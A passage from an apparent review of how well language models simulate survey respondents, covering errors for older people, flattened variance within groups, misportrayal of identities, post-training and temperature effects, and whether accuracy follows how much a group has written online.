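Putting exact ages in the prompts and reporting the results in narrower age groups may not solve the problem if the model barely distinguishes between those ages. GPT-4o's descriptions of people aged 70, 80 and 90 were much more alike than its descriptions of people aged 30, 40 and 50. Hong and Choi's similarity scores, where 1 means identical, were 0.73 to 0.90 among the older ages and 0.21 to 0.53 among the younger ones.

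### Older people missing from the benchmark

Checking narrower groups also requires more older respondents, and surveys often have few. Li and colleagues' main Polish sample included only 98 people aged 65 and over. Because some of them are weighted much more heavily than others, the sample is about as precise as an unweighted one of 70. The 95% interval for the Polish age gap is therefore wide, from −1.63 to −0.57. It is still precise enough to show that Terra and Mistral put the age groups in the wrong order, but the sample is too small to give separate figures for people in their seventies, eighties and nineties.

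Online panels have a more serious problem, because they leave out people who don't use the internet. Suppose a quarter of older people are offline, and 30% of them find it easy to get a doctor's appointment, compared with 60% of older people who are online. The true figure is 52.5%, but an online panel gives 60%. Judged against that panel, a simulation that gives 60% would seem perfect, and one that gives the correct figure would seem wrong by 7.5 points. Weighting the panel by age doesn't help, since it only gives more weight to older people who are online. Language models also learn mostly from online text, so the model and the panel could easily be wrong in the same direction.

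The EU Loneliness Survey offers a partial check on this. For the main sample, the survey's organisers recruited people by dialling random telephone numbers or, in Sweden, by drawing addresses, and they interviewed people without internet access by telephone. They collected a second sample from commercial online panels. In France, the loneliness gap between older and younger people was −1.00 in the main sample but −0.52 in the online one, because older people in the online sample reported more loneliness than those in the main sample and younger people reported slightly less. Terra's direct estimate of the French gap differed from the main sample's gap by 0.04 points and from the online sample's by 0.43.

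Li and colleagues warn that the two samples differ in more than internet access, and sampling noise could also explain some of the difference. Younger people were lonelier in both samples in all four countries, so the models that showed older people as lonelier were wrong whichever sample is used. In France, however, the choice of sample changed which method estimated the gap more accurately for both Terra and DeepSeek.

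Interviewing people at home reaches those who are offline, but it can still miss some of the oldest people. The European Social Survey covers only private households, so it leaves out people in care homes. Researchers can't use even a good general survey like this one to check whether a model simulates care home residents accurately.

### How far the claim holds

Language models simulate older people less accurately than younger people in some cases and more accurately in others, depending on the model, the question and the method. The evidence of lower accuracy is therefore weaker for older people than for people with less education. The strongest evidence comes from the loneliness study, where personas were less accurate for older people than for younger ones in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and country, but even there direct estimation was less accurate for older people in only 3.

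Some models do simulate older people less accurately on some questions, and the errors can be large enough to reverse a practical decision. The errors are also harder to correct because they follow no consistent pattern. For example, lowering loneliness scores to correct Mistral's error would make DeepSeek's scores less accurate.

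## Do simulated members of a group differ from one another as much as real ones?

The loneliness results concerned averages, but a charity that visits lonely people also needs to know how much older Poles differ from one another. The usual measure is variance, the average squared distance between people's answers and the mean. On a yes-or-no question where a share p of people answer yes, the variance is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when people split evenly and zero when they all agree.

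### Variance within groups and between them

People in a population differ partly because members of the same group disagree and partly because the groups have different averages. Write w for a group's share of the population, v for the variance among its members, m with a subscript for its average, and m alone for the overall average. Then

$$\text{total variance}=\underbrace{\sum_g w_g v_g}_{\text{within groups}}+\underbrace{\sum_g w_g (m_g-m)^2}_{\text{between groups}}$$

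Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of group A and 40% of group B answer yes. Overall, 50% answer yes, so the total variance is 0.25. The variance within each group is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each group's average is 0.1 away from the overall average, so the difference between the groups adds 0.1² = 0.01. Differences among people in the same group therefore account for 96% of the total variance.

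Here are three ways to simulate these groups badly:

| | A: yes | B: yes | Within | Between | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60% | 40% | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Opposed groups | 95% | 5% | 0.0475 | 0.2025 | 0.25 |
| Identical groups | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Nearly everyone says yes | 95% | 95% | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.0475 |

When the simulated groups are opposed, the total variance exactly matches the real value, but within-group variance falls by four fifths and the gap between the groups grows from 20 to 90 points. Flattening and exaggerated group differences occur together here because the members of each group now agree with one another, and the two groups give opposite answers. If both groups settle on the same answer, there is just as much flattening but no gap. A model can also make the groups identical without flattening either of them.

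A researcher therefore has to measure the two parts separately. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) uses two ratios. The first is the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) among a group's simulated members divided by that among its real members. The second is the simulated distance between groups divided by the real distance. For the opposed groups, the ratios would be 0.44 and 4.5.

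On a five-point scale, a simulation can match a group's average answer and still lose most of the variation among its members. This can't happen on a yes-or-no question, because the average determines the variance, so a simulation with too little variation also has the wrong average.

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues found in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024) that simulated members of a group vary less than real ones, according to Doudkin. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, summarise the same study as finding smaller effective sample sizes, meaning that a simulated sample provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent answers. Doudkin's own panels show how this can happen. Each had 500 simulated respondents described by four attributes, but only 57 to 120 different descriptions,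 and respondents with the same description gave nearly the same answers.

This would distort regressions, which researchers use to estimate how strongly a trait such as age or race is associated with an answer. With two groups, the regression coefficient for group membership is the gap between them, so the opposed groups would give 0.90 instead of 0.20. The low variance would also make the wrong figure look precise. With 500 simulated people in each group, the 95% interval would run from about 0.87 to 0.93.

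### Misportrayal, flattening and essentialising

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) made the most detailed comparison with real people in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They recruited 3,200 Americans and covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, race and gender together, age or disability. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, all from 2023 and now very old. Each model answered every question 100 times per identity, mostly in free text.

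Wang and colleagues asked what it is like to be a member of a particular group in America today, what respondents thought about political issues such as immigration, and whether certain messages were offensive. They compared the models' answers with those of group members and of outsiders imitating the group. They suspected that the models would resemble the outsiders, because people rarely state their identity when they write online, and text that mentions a group is often written by someone outside it.

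For some groups, the models' answers were closer to those of outsiders than to those of members. On the question about life in America, six measures of similarity and four models gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models were significantly closer to outsiders in 23 of them for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On politics, the models were closer to outsiders in more than half of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, people with impaired vision, Generation Z and women. For example, when GPT-4 discussed immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. The effect did not appear when the models judged whether messages were offensive.

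White people aren't a marginalised group, so misportrayal isn't limited to disadvantaged groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that white Americans seldom mention their own race, leaving others to write about it. Baby boomers, who were 59 to 77 at the time, weren't among the groups the models mostly misportrayed on either kind of question. The differences are also hard to interpret where members and outsiders gave similar answers, as they often did.

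Wang and colleagues found that all four models gave less varied answers than real members of the group did, on every question and by nearly every measure. They also had each answer rated on a five-point scale, with human participants rating their own answers and GPT-3.5 rating the models'. In 100 attempts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five points. The use of different raters could account for some of the difference between models and people on this scale, but the measures based directly on the text also showed less variety in the models' answers.

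When asked about being non-binary, the models often wrote about having their pronouns ignored. Real participants disagreed about pronouns, and one used both "he" and "they". A researcher who read only the simulated answers would have missed that disagreement.

The third problem, essentialising, means treating an identity as a fixed trait that determines how a person thinks. Some designers add identities to prompts only to get a wider range of ideas, for example about how a new app could cause harm. Wang and colleagues tested whether demographic identities are necessary for this by replacing race, gender and age with star signs, personality types, political leanings or short descriptions of random people. All four models could produce their widest range of answers without the demographic identities, and three did so with the random descriptions. Those descriptions had an advantage because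 the models tended to repeat details from them. The test also didn't compare the answers with those of real people, so it shows that designers can get variety without racial labels, but not that the variety is realistic.

Wang and colleagues also found that the models exaggerated the differences between identities even more than the human outsiders did. The opposed groups in the table show both this exaggeration and the flattening. Pew's simulated respondents seem to follow the same pattern, with near-universal answers and exaggerated group differences.

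### Do underrepresented groups lose more variety?

Wang and colleagues found flattening in nearly every group, including white men. They argue that flattening does more harm to marginalised groups because others have long portrayed those groups as one-dimensional. This argument would hold even if every group lost the same amount of variety.

Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, tested whether GPT-3.5 portrays some groups as less varied than others. Psychologists had found that people tend to see members of less powerful groups as more alike, a tendency called "homogeneity bias". Lee and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 52,000 texts of about 30 words, such as stories and biographies, about men and women from four racial or ethnic groups. They used another language model to convert each text into a list of numbers representing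 its meaning, then measured how similar the texts about each group were to one another.

Texts that GPT-3.5 wrote about African Americans were more alike than those it wrote about white Americans, by 0.33 standard deviations. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans, but only 0.04 between women and men. The racial differences were in the same direction on six other measures of similarity. GPT-3.5 wrote more often about hardship when the subject was from a minority, but this explained only part of the result, because the texts about minorities were also more alike within each topic.

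These results are less certain than the statistical tests suggest. Lee and colleagues compared about 13 million pairs of texts, but each text appears in 499 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. The consistency of the results across measures is better evidence than the tests.

The bias may also be less general than this suggests. In *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, Lee and Lai (2024) had GPT-4 complete descriptions of 18 features of situations with a single word or expression, which let them measure variety without a second language model. The bias varied considerably with the situation and the prompt, and they suggest that some earlier findings may have come from the models used to measure similarity. *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain* (2025) measured how uncertain six models were about each next token as they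 wrote stories about different groups, and concluded that this uncertainty doesn't explain the bias.

None of these experiments on texts asked a model to answer a survey, and none measured how much real people vary for comparison. Real members of one group may agree more than real members of another. Suppose the variance among real people is 0.24 in one group and 0.16 in the other, and a simulation gives 0.12 and 0.08. The second group looks more uniform, but the simulation has halved the variance in both. A fair comparison would use the ratio of simulated to real variance for each group.

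There is good evidence that models understate how much people differ within almost every group, but much weaker evidence that they do this more for underrepresented groups. The racial difference in GPT-3.5's stories justifies checking for one in surveys, but we can't use it to estimate how large that difference would be.

### Favouring the likeliest answer

The simplest cause of low variance is that a model gives the most likely answer far too often. Suppose it always gives the most common answer for the group. If 60% of one group and 40% of another would say yes, the simulated figures are 100% and 0%, and a 20-point gap becomes a 100-point gap. If 80% and 60% would say yes, both simulated figures are 100%, and the 20-point gap disappears.

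Models' tendency to favour the most likely answer could partly explain why some studies found exaggerated group differences and others found groups too much alike. Most Democrats disagree with most Republicans on many political questions, so favouring the most likely answer exaggerates the difference between the parties. Most people in every group didn't visit an emergency room last year, so the same tendency makes the groups identical on that question.

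Doudkin asked simulated respondents to tick every option that applied to them in questions about media use, life events and the most important issues facing Germany. In 66 of the 128 combinations of model and option, no respondent ticked the option. With two of three models, no simulated German named immigration as an important issue, though 23% of real Germans did. None of the five models tested on life events produced a respondent who had married, had a child or been a victim of crime in the past year.

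Chance could explain some of these gaps more easily than others. Doudkin's panels contained only around 100 different descriptions, and only 2.5% of the real respondents had had a child. A random sample of 100 real people would have about an 8% chance of including nobody who had. But the chance that a sample of that size would include nobody who names immigration is negligible. As with the missing emergency-room visits, many of these omissions barely affect the average error, though the people left out may be the ones a survey needs to find.

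In the same experiment, Doudkin compared 30 narrow demographic groups using two models. When simulated respondents had to tick options, only 4 or 5 of the 13 life events varied between groups. When he asked for the probability of each event instead, the typical correlation between simulated and real group differences was 0.79 for one model and 0.86 for the other. Those correlations are probably too high, because he had chosen groups that differed a lot. Still, the probabilities contained useful information about the groups, and most of it was lost when the models had to tick options.

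Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o each of 100 combinations of persona and question 50 times. For 57 of them, the model gave the same answer every time. Each persona listed only six attributes, and the many real people who share those attributes don't all agree. This consistency would be fine for a digital twin of one person, since a real person should answer fairly consistently.

Simulated answers can also vary too little when no opinion is involved. When Jang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A in all 200 attempts. When they swapped the percentages, it always answered B. Yet when they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

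### What post-training changes

Wang and colleagues blame flattening on the first pass of training, which they say rewards a model for producing the more likely text. But the usual training penalty actually favours keeping the minority answer. Suppose 60% of the texts continue with yes and 40% with no. If the model gives yes a probability of q, its average penalty is

$$-0.6\ln q-0.4\ln(1-q)$$

The penalty is 0.67 when q is 0.60 and 1.23 when q is 0.95. The model minimizes the penalty by matching the real shares, because a near-certain prediction of yes incurs a large penalty whenever the answer in the text is no.

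The evidence points more to post-training. Jang and colleagues asked three small base models and their post-trained versions to produce answers in stated proportions. After post-training, the total variation distance from the requested proportions rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. OLMo 2's developers released a version from every training stage, and the distance rose at each stage, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.44 for the final one. Further training on ordinary text and code didn't have this effect on Qwen. The base models also missed the requested proportions, so post-training seems to make an existing weakness much worse.

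Post-training can sharpen a distribution because it rewards the replies people prefer. In a common form of it, the ideal model multiplies the base probability of each reply by an exponential of its reward:

$$p_{\text{new}}(\text{reply})\propto p_{\text{base}}(\text{reply})\times e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$$

Here β controls how closely the model must stay to its base version. Suppose the base model answers yes 60% of the time and no 40%, and the reward for yes is higher by 2β. The odds of yes rise from 1.5 to about 11, so the tuned model answers yes 92% of the time. This could happen because raters preferred replies that sound typical or sensible, even if they didn't dislike the minority's opinion.

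Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, tested when this matters. They combined 20 datasets of human answers, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas, and asked 45 models to predict the share of people choosing each option. Their score is based on total variation distance:

$$S=100\left(1-\frac{\text{distance from the real shares}}{\text{distance of an even split from the real shares}}\right)$$

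A perfect prediction scores 100, and guessing that every option is equally popular scores 0. Hu and colleagues averaged the score's denominator over each dataset, because it would be zero for any question where people split evenly across the options. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

They also compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions and sorted the questions by how much people disagreed. They measured disagreement with normalised entropy, which is 0 when everybody agrees and 1 when every option is equally popular. Post-training raised the score by up to 40 points where people agreed, but the benefit shrank as disagreement grew and became a loss above an entropy of about 0.8. On a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 is a split of roughly 76% to 24%, so a 60% to 40% split is well above the threshold.

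The correlation between disagreement and the benefit of post-training was extremely strong (−0.942), but Hu and colleagues calculated it from averages over sets of similar questions, which removes most of the variation between individual questions. They also read the base models' probabilities directly but asked the post-trained models to state percentages, so the models differed in how they were measured as well as in how they were trained.

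Post-training also has benefits, though. Hu and colleagues estimated that the loss of entropy lowered the models' scores by 1.7 points on average, while the other effects of post-training, probably including better instruction-following, raised them by 6.5. Returning to a base model would therefore restore some variety but could make the simulation worse overall.

Simulating a particular group was also harder than simulating the whole population. The score fell by 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice, 5.0 for political groups, 4.5 for income groups and 2.6 for education groups, but only 1.5 for age groups. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed the most, so the drops would probably be smaller on ordinary questions. Each figure is an average over every group in a category, so the figures don't show whether the score fell more for poor people than for rich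 people.

### Why a higher temperature doesn't restore real variety

Researchers can make answers more random by raising the temperature. Before a model draws an answer, it gives each option a score s, and the temperature T determines how much a difference in scores matters:

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B}=e^{(s_A-s_B)/T}$$

In some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4o's scores for its top two options differed by more than 14. At a temperature of 1, a difference of 14 makes the leading option about 1.2 million times as likely as the other. At 2, the highest temperature OpenAI allows, it is still about 1,100 times as likely. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17.

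Raising the temperature can vary the answers more when the differences between their probabilities are smaller, but it often isn't enough. *B-score* (2025) asked GPT-4o for a random digit at a temperature of 1.5, and it still chose 7 about 40% of the time, four times as often as it should. Another common setting, top p, can remove variety altogether. It limits the model to the most likely options that together reach a chosen probability. If that is 90% and one answer has a probability of 95%, the model will never give any other.

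In free text, a high temperature also affects every word. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature until its replies became nonsense at 1.4. The variety of words reached the human level only at that temperature, and the variety of meanings was still lower than in human replies.

Even if researchers could raise the temperature without limit, doing so would only pull the answer options towards equal shares. Suppose 60% of real people in one group and 40% in another say yes, but the model gives 95% for both groups. Any temperature that lowers the first group to 60% also lowers the second to 60%. The simulated members of each group then disagree more with one another, but the two groups still don't differ.

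A real person's answers to different questions are also correlated. Suppose that among 72-year-old women with a certain profile, 40% distrust banks, 40% distrust the government and 30% distrust both. If a model draws each answer independently, even at the right rates, only 16% of the simulated women will distrust both. That is about half the real share, even though the answers to each question have the right variance.

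Jang and colleagues got more useful variation by changing the prompt from call to call. They reordered the options, reworded the question and moved the persona within the prompt. This reduced the total variation distance between the simulated answers and real Pew answers from 0.46 to 0.36, and the simulated gaps between Democrats and Republicans followed the real ones more closely. In a smaller test on 20 questions, the improvement was about seven times as large as the one from raising the temperature to 1.5. Direct estimation was more accurate, with a distance of 0.22, but it doesn't simulate individual respondents.

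## Does accuracy follow how much a group has written online?

When a model simulates a group badly, researchers often blame the training text, because the group's members wrote too little of it. This training-data hypothesis is a chain of five claims: the group uses the internet less, its members publish less when they are online, developers collect less of what they publish, filters discard more of what developers collect, and the model learns less about the group as a result.

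The losses multiply. For a group with N members, the amount of its text that reaches the model is

$$\text{text}=N\times o\times w\times c\times k$$

where o is the share of members who are online, w is how much each of them publishes, c is the share of that text that developers collect, and k is the share that survives the filters. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, puts internet use at 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. Between two countries of equal size, that alone gives the rich one 2.9 times as many possible writers. If each of them also publishes twice as much, and the filters keep 80% of their text but only 60% of the poor country's, the rich country contributes almost eight times as much text. (The last three figures are made up.) Differences in internet use can therefore greatly understate differences in text.

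### Who is online and who writes

About 76% of the world's people use the internet, and 2 billion don't. ITU reports a much wider gap in internet use between rich and poor countries than between cities and rural areas, men and women, or young people and everyone else. In cities, 82% of people are online, compared with 63% in rural areas. Among men it is 79%, compared with 74% of women, and among people aged 15 to 24 it is 86%, compared with 74% of everyone else. But "everyone else" includes small children as well as people in their nineties, so we can learn little about older people from that comparison.

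Income also matters within rich countries. Telecompetitor's *Youngest, poorest Americans most likely not to have home internet* reports Pew's 2025 finding that about 54% of Americans with household incomes under $30,000 subscribed to broadband at home, compared with 94% of households with six-figure incomes. But home subscriptions are a poor guide to who is online, because the youngest Americans are also among the most likely to lack home internet, and many of them presumably go online by phone.

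Internet use is also a poor guide to who writes online. About four in ten Americans describe their internet use as almost constant, according to Pew Research Center, but a person can read, watch videos and send private messages all day without publishing anything. Of the steps in this argument, the one from internet use to published text has the least evidence, and researchers usually skip it by using internet use as a stand-in for text.

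### What the filters remove

Developers discard much of the text they collect because it looks like spam, abuse or poor writing. The best-known evidence on whose text they discard is now old. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a dataset that Google built from a 2019 copy of the web. One filter deleted every page containing a banned word, which removed about 42% of the pages in African American English but only about 6% of those in white American English.

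In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3, which favoured pages resembling sources such as Wikipedia and books. They ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas.

Filters have changed since then. FineWeb-Edu, a dataset that the company Hugging Face released in 2024, keeps pages that a classifier trained on Llama 3's ratings judges to be educational. This could plausibly favour educated writers too, but the older studies can't show that it does, and leading developers now rarely publish how they filter text.

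### Text by a group and text about it

A model can also learn about a group from what other people write. A lot of English-language news has been written about Iraq, presumably mostly by people who aren't Iraqi. It covers wars and elections but rarely mentions how much Iraqis trust their families. The chain above includes only text written by a group, so the hypothesis also depends on the assumption that text about the group doesn't make up for what the group hasn't written.

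Text about a group could even make a model's simulation of that group less accurate. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, asked a model made by Anthropic whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of both Russians and Americans call it unacceptable. The model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 0.8% by default. When prompted to answer as someone from Russia would, it gave "unacceptable" 73.9% and "morally acceptable" 0.5%, though 42.1% of Russians choose "morally acceptable".

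The model justified its answer by citing traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity, which is how an outsider might describe Russia. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that simulated answers for some American identities resembled outsiders' imitations of those groups. More text containing outsiders' descriptions would presumably make the simulation worse.

### Accuracy across countries

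Most tests of the hypothesis compare countries, because internet use varies widely between them. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT the World Values Survey, sampling 1,000 answers to each question without describing a respondent. They compared GPT's average answers with those of people in 65 countries and territories. The answers were more similar in places where more people were online (r = 0.69) and less similar in places that scored as more culturally distant from the United States (r = −0.70). Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the least similar to GPT.

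That was a test of default answers, and so was the main experiment by Durmus and colleagues. In their experiment, the answers came closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and parts of Europe and South America. But the pattern also appears when researchers tell the model whom to answer as. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) used nine open models from 2023 and 2024 to simulate 2,420 groups in 59 countries. Each group was defined by country and two other traits, such as age and income. For most models, accuracy rose with internet use, GDP per person and the quality of government. It was higher in Australia, North America and Europe than in Middle Eastern countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq.

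On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models' average accuracy ranged from 0.54 to 0.74, and the gap between a model's best and worst country ranged from 0.10 to 0.14. Higher average accuracy didn't come with a smaller gap. GLM-4-9B, a Chinese model, was the most accurate overall and also had the widest gap.

Smaller studies have mostly had similar results. *Synthetic Participants in Behavioural Scientific Research*, a master's thesis at the London School of Economics, compared simulated answers with those of 600 people in the United States and Egypt. The simulated answers were considerably less accurate for Egypt, even though one of the three models was Claude Sonnet 4, newer than any that Jian and colleagues tested. *Representation Bias in Political Sample Simulations with Large Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 simulated Americans' opinions better than Chinese people's. Many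 of the Chinese answers came from Zuobiao, an online political quiz taken by volunteers, so a lack of internet access can't explain that result.

### Text or wealth?

The countries where most people are online are also rich, and they have many opinions in common. In the data of Atari and colleagues, GPT's similarity to a country had a correlation of 0.85 with GDP per person, well above the 0.69 for internet use. We can estimate what internet use adds once wealth is known. With r for each correlation, and the letters S, I and W for similarity, internet use and wealth, the partial correlation is

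$$r_{SI\cdot W}=\frac{r_{SI}-r_{SW}\,r_{IW}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SW}^2)(1-r_{IW}^2)}}$$

If we guess that internet use and wealth have a correlation of 0.8, the correlation between internet use and GPT's similarity to a country is 0.03 after controlling for wealth. Internet use would then add almost nothing to wealth as a predictor of that similarity. If we guess 0.7 instead, the result is 0.25, so the conclusion depends on the guess. Wealth might also be a better measure than internet use of how much text a country has written online, since people with more schooling and free time probably write more.

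Some countries fit the hypothesis badly. GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a cluster that included Canada, Germany and Andorra. Uruguay has about 3.5 million people and Andorra fewer than 100,000, so neither can have written much of the training text. Their people probably match GPT because they share opinions with larger populations that wrote more of that text.

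Andorra also shows why the share of people online is a strange measure to use here. How much a model can learn about a country presumably depends on the total amount of text, but internet penetration measures at best the amount per person. China, for example, has a smaller share of its population online than New Zealand but hundreds of millions more internet users.

More training text overall doesn't seem to help either. Meta trained Llama 3 on about seven times as much text as Llama 2. But when Jian and colleagues tested similarly sized versions of each, Llama 3 was slightly less accurate (0.628 compared with 0.642), and its accuracy was no more even across countries.

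Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action worldwide*, compared language models' errors with internet use in 125 countries. Four models directly estimated what share of their compatriots people think would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. People usually underestimate this share, by 28.7 percentage points on average. The models' errors were smaller where more people were online, but internet use explained only 8% to 24% of the variation in error, depending on the model, while GDP per person explained 11% to 27%.

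Even this modest association may have little to do with what the models had read about each country. Powdthavee and Geiger included each country's income, education, climate and actual willingness to pay in the prompt. When they attached the wrong country names to those figures, the average errors barely changed.

The association could instead arise because models apply the same rule of thumb to every country, and it fits some better than others. Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose errors were most closely related to internet use, estimated an average gap of 14.2 points between real and perceived willingness. A model that assumed this gap everywhere would be off by less than 2 points in France, where the real gap is 12.6, and by about 30 points in Guinea, where it is 44.3.

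### Does the language matter?

Qu and Wang (2024), in *Performance and biases of Large Language Models in public opinion simulation*, tried to separate the effects of culture, wealth and language. They had GPT-3.5 answer as people from six countries on whether to put the environment or the economy first, and used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement with real survey answers, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.239 for the United States, 0.024 for Japan and 0.006 for South Africa. Agreement had a correlation of 0.971 with whether a country was Western, 0.557 with whether it was developed and 0.101 with whether it was English-speaking.

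Six countries are too few to estimate these correlations reliably. The 95% interval around the correlation of 0.557 runs from roughly −0.46 to 0.94, and the figure for culture mostly reflects the fact that the United States and Sweden scored higher than the other four. Qu and Wang also counted South Africa as English-speaking, although most South Africans speak another language at home. Japan still fits the training-data hypothesis poorly, because it scored below the United States and Sweden even though it is rich, well connected and has produced an enormous amount of online text, and even though Qu and Wang asked the question in Japanese.

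If a model learned about Jordanians mainly from Arabic text, an Arabic prompt might draw on that text better than an English one. Jian and colleagues found an example. When people have to choose between freedom and security, 70% of Americans choose freedom and 90% of Jordanians choose security. Qwen2.5-72B gave freedom a probability of 100% for Jordanians when prompted in English, but gave security a probability of 79.2% when prompted in Arabic.

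The model could produce roughly the right answer for Jordan in Arabic, so a shortage of text can't be the whole reason it failed in English. But it might favour security in Arabic whichever nationality it simulates. Simulating Americans in Arabic would show whether it had learned something about Jordanians in particular.

Prompts in Chinese, Arabic and Spanish usually raised accuracy in that study, although the Llama 3 models became less accurate for Arabic-speaking countries. Other researchers found less benefit. Durmus and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, but the answers were still closest to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that a multilingual model's moral judgements varied with the language of the question, but this variation did not preserve the differences between countries.

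*A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) found no consistent improvement from prompting in Chinese, and no distinct advantage for DeepSeek, a Chinese model, over American models in simulating Chinese opinion. DeepSeek's developers presumably trained it on a larger share of Chinese text, so it should have had an advantage if accuracy followed how much a group has written online.

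### Adding text

A more direct test is to give a model more text from a group and see whether the simulation improves. Jian and colleagues compared Llama 2 with six versions that another team had trained further on a mixture of English and one other language: Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish. Accuracy rose on average for speakers of all six languages, as the hypothesis predicts.

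But the gains were small. For Arabic, the average gain was about 1.6%, with results ranging from a loss of 1.2% in Jordan to a gain of 3.4% in Morocco. The average gain raised accuracy by 0.01 from about 0.64, which is roughly a tenth of the gap between Llama 2's best and worst countries. The comparison model got no extra text, so some of the gain could come from further training of any kind. Testing the Thai version on Egyptians would help separate that effect from the effect of the Arabic text.

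Jordan may not have benefited because much Arabic text isn't by Jordanians. For the same reason, this is a weak test for groups within a country. Adding English text to a model wouldn't show whether a lack of text by Americans without degrees makes simulations of them less accurate.

### Does post-training create the gap?

Developers also choose whose judgements to use in post-training. North Americans supplied most of the human feedback for the model that Durmus and colleagues tested, so its American opinions could come from that feedback instead of from the pretraining text. But the researchers varied the amount of training on human feedback and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled.

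Jian and colleagues further trained five models on preferences between replies, supplied by either people or GPT. Most of the resulting versions were no more accurate than before, and the differences between countries mostly stayed about the same or grew. All five models had already been trained to follow instructions, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of that earlier post-training.

For income groups in the United States, post-training seems to matter more than how much a group has written. The base models that Santurkar and colleagues tested gave answers closest to those of people with lower incomes, while the tuned models' answers were closest to those of people with higher incomes. If a lack of text by poor people were the main problem, the base models should already have matched richer people better.

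### The pull toward the majority's answer

A model can simulate a minority badly even if it has learned about every group equally well. Suppose 60% of the majority and 40% of the minority answer yes to a question, and the majority makes up 85% of the population. The population average is 0.85 × 60 + 0.15 × 40 = 57%. If the model predicts this average for both groups, it is wrong by 3 points for the majority and by 17 for the minority.

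In general, if the majority makes up a share s of the population and the two groups differ by D points, the errors are

$$\text{majority's error}=(1-s)D,\qquad \text{minority's error}=sD$$

The minority's error is therefore s/(1 − s) times as large as the majority's, or 5.7 times in the example. This ratio depends only on the sizes of the groups, so it can arise even when there is no shortage of text, no prejudice and no difference in what the model has learned about each group.

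Some evidence suggests that models give similar answers for different populations. Over 95% of Iraqis and about 60% of Americans say they trust their family completely, but only around 40% of GLM-4-9B's simulated respondents did for either country. Jian and colleagues describe this as a pull towards the American answer, and on more than half of the questions GLM's simulated Iraqis were closer to real Americans than to real Iraqis. On the family question, though, the model's figure was also about 20 points too low for Americans. It seems to have produced the same wrong answer for both countries, which happened to be further from the truth for Iraq.

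How much a group has written can still affect which average the model gives. If the minority in the example wrote only 5% of the text, the average of the text would be 59%, and the error would be 1 point for the majority and 19 for the minority. Cutting the minority's share of the text to a third of its share of the population adds only 2 points to an error that was already 17, so a small group's size affects its error much more than its underrepresentation does.

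The text matters far more for people without degrees. In the earlier example, 50% of them and 60% of graduates supported a policy, and the population average was closer to the 50%. But if graduates wrote 80% of the text, the average across the text would be 58%, which is 8 points too high for people without degrees and only 2 points too low for graduates.

Models may do worse for people without degrees because their answers are pulled toward the average of the people who write, or because they were post-trained on the judgements of raters with degrees. A pull toward the average of the whole population can't explain the gap. GPT's description of an average person seems closer to the people who write than to humanity as a whole. When Atari and colleagues asked it how an average person might complete "I am", it mostly listed personal traits, as people in rich Western countries tend to do, instead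 of family ties and social roles.

### Telling the explanations apart

The two explanations overlap, because a model with little text about a group may well fall back on the majority's answer. They still differ in what they predict:

| Case | If the cause is too little text | If the cause is a pull toward the common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | The gap is there before post-training | The gap grows if post-training makes the common answer more likely |
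| A small group that agrees with the majority | Inaccurate, unless the model falls back on the majority's answer | Accurate |
| A group that has written a lot but disagrees | Accurate | Inaccurate |
| A model trained on more text by a group | That group gains the most | Little change, unless the model starts to use the profile more |

The evidence on base models is mixed. Santurkar and colleagues saw answers shift after post-training, while Durmus and colleagues found that more post-training had little effect. Both results concern default answers, given without a persona. A proper test would give a base model and its post-trained version the same personas and compare the gaps in accuracy between groups.

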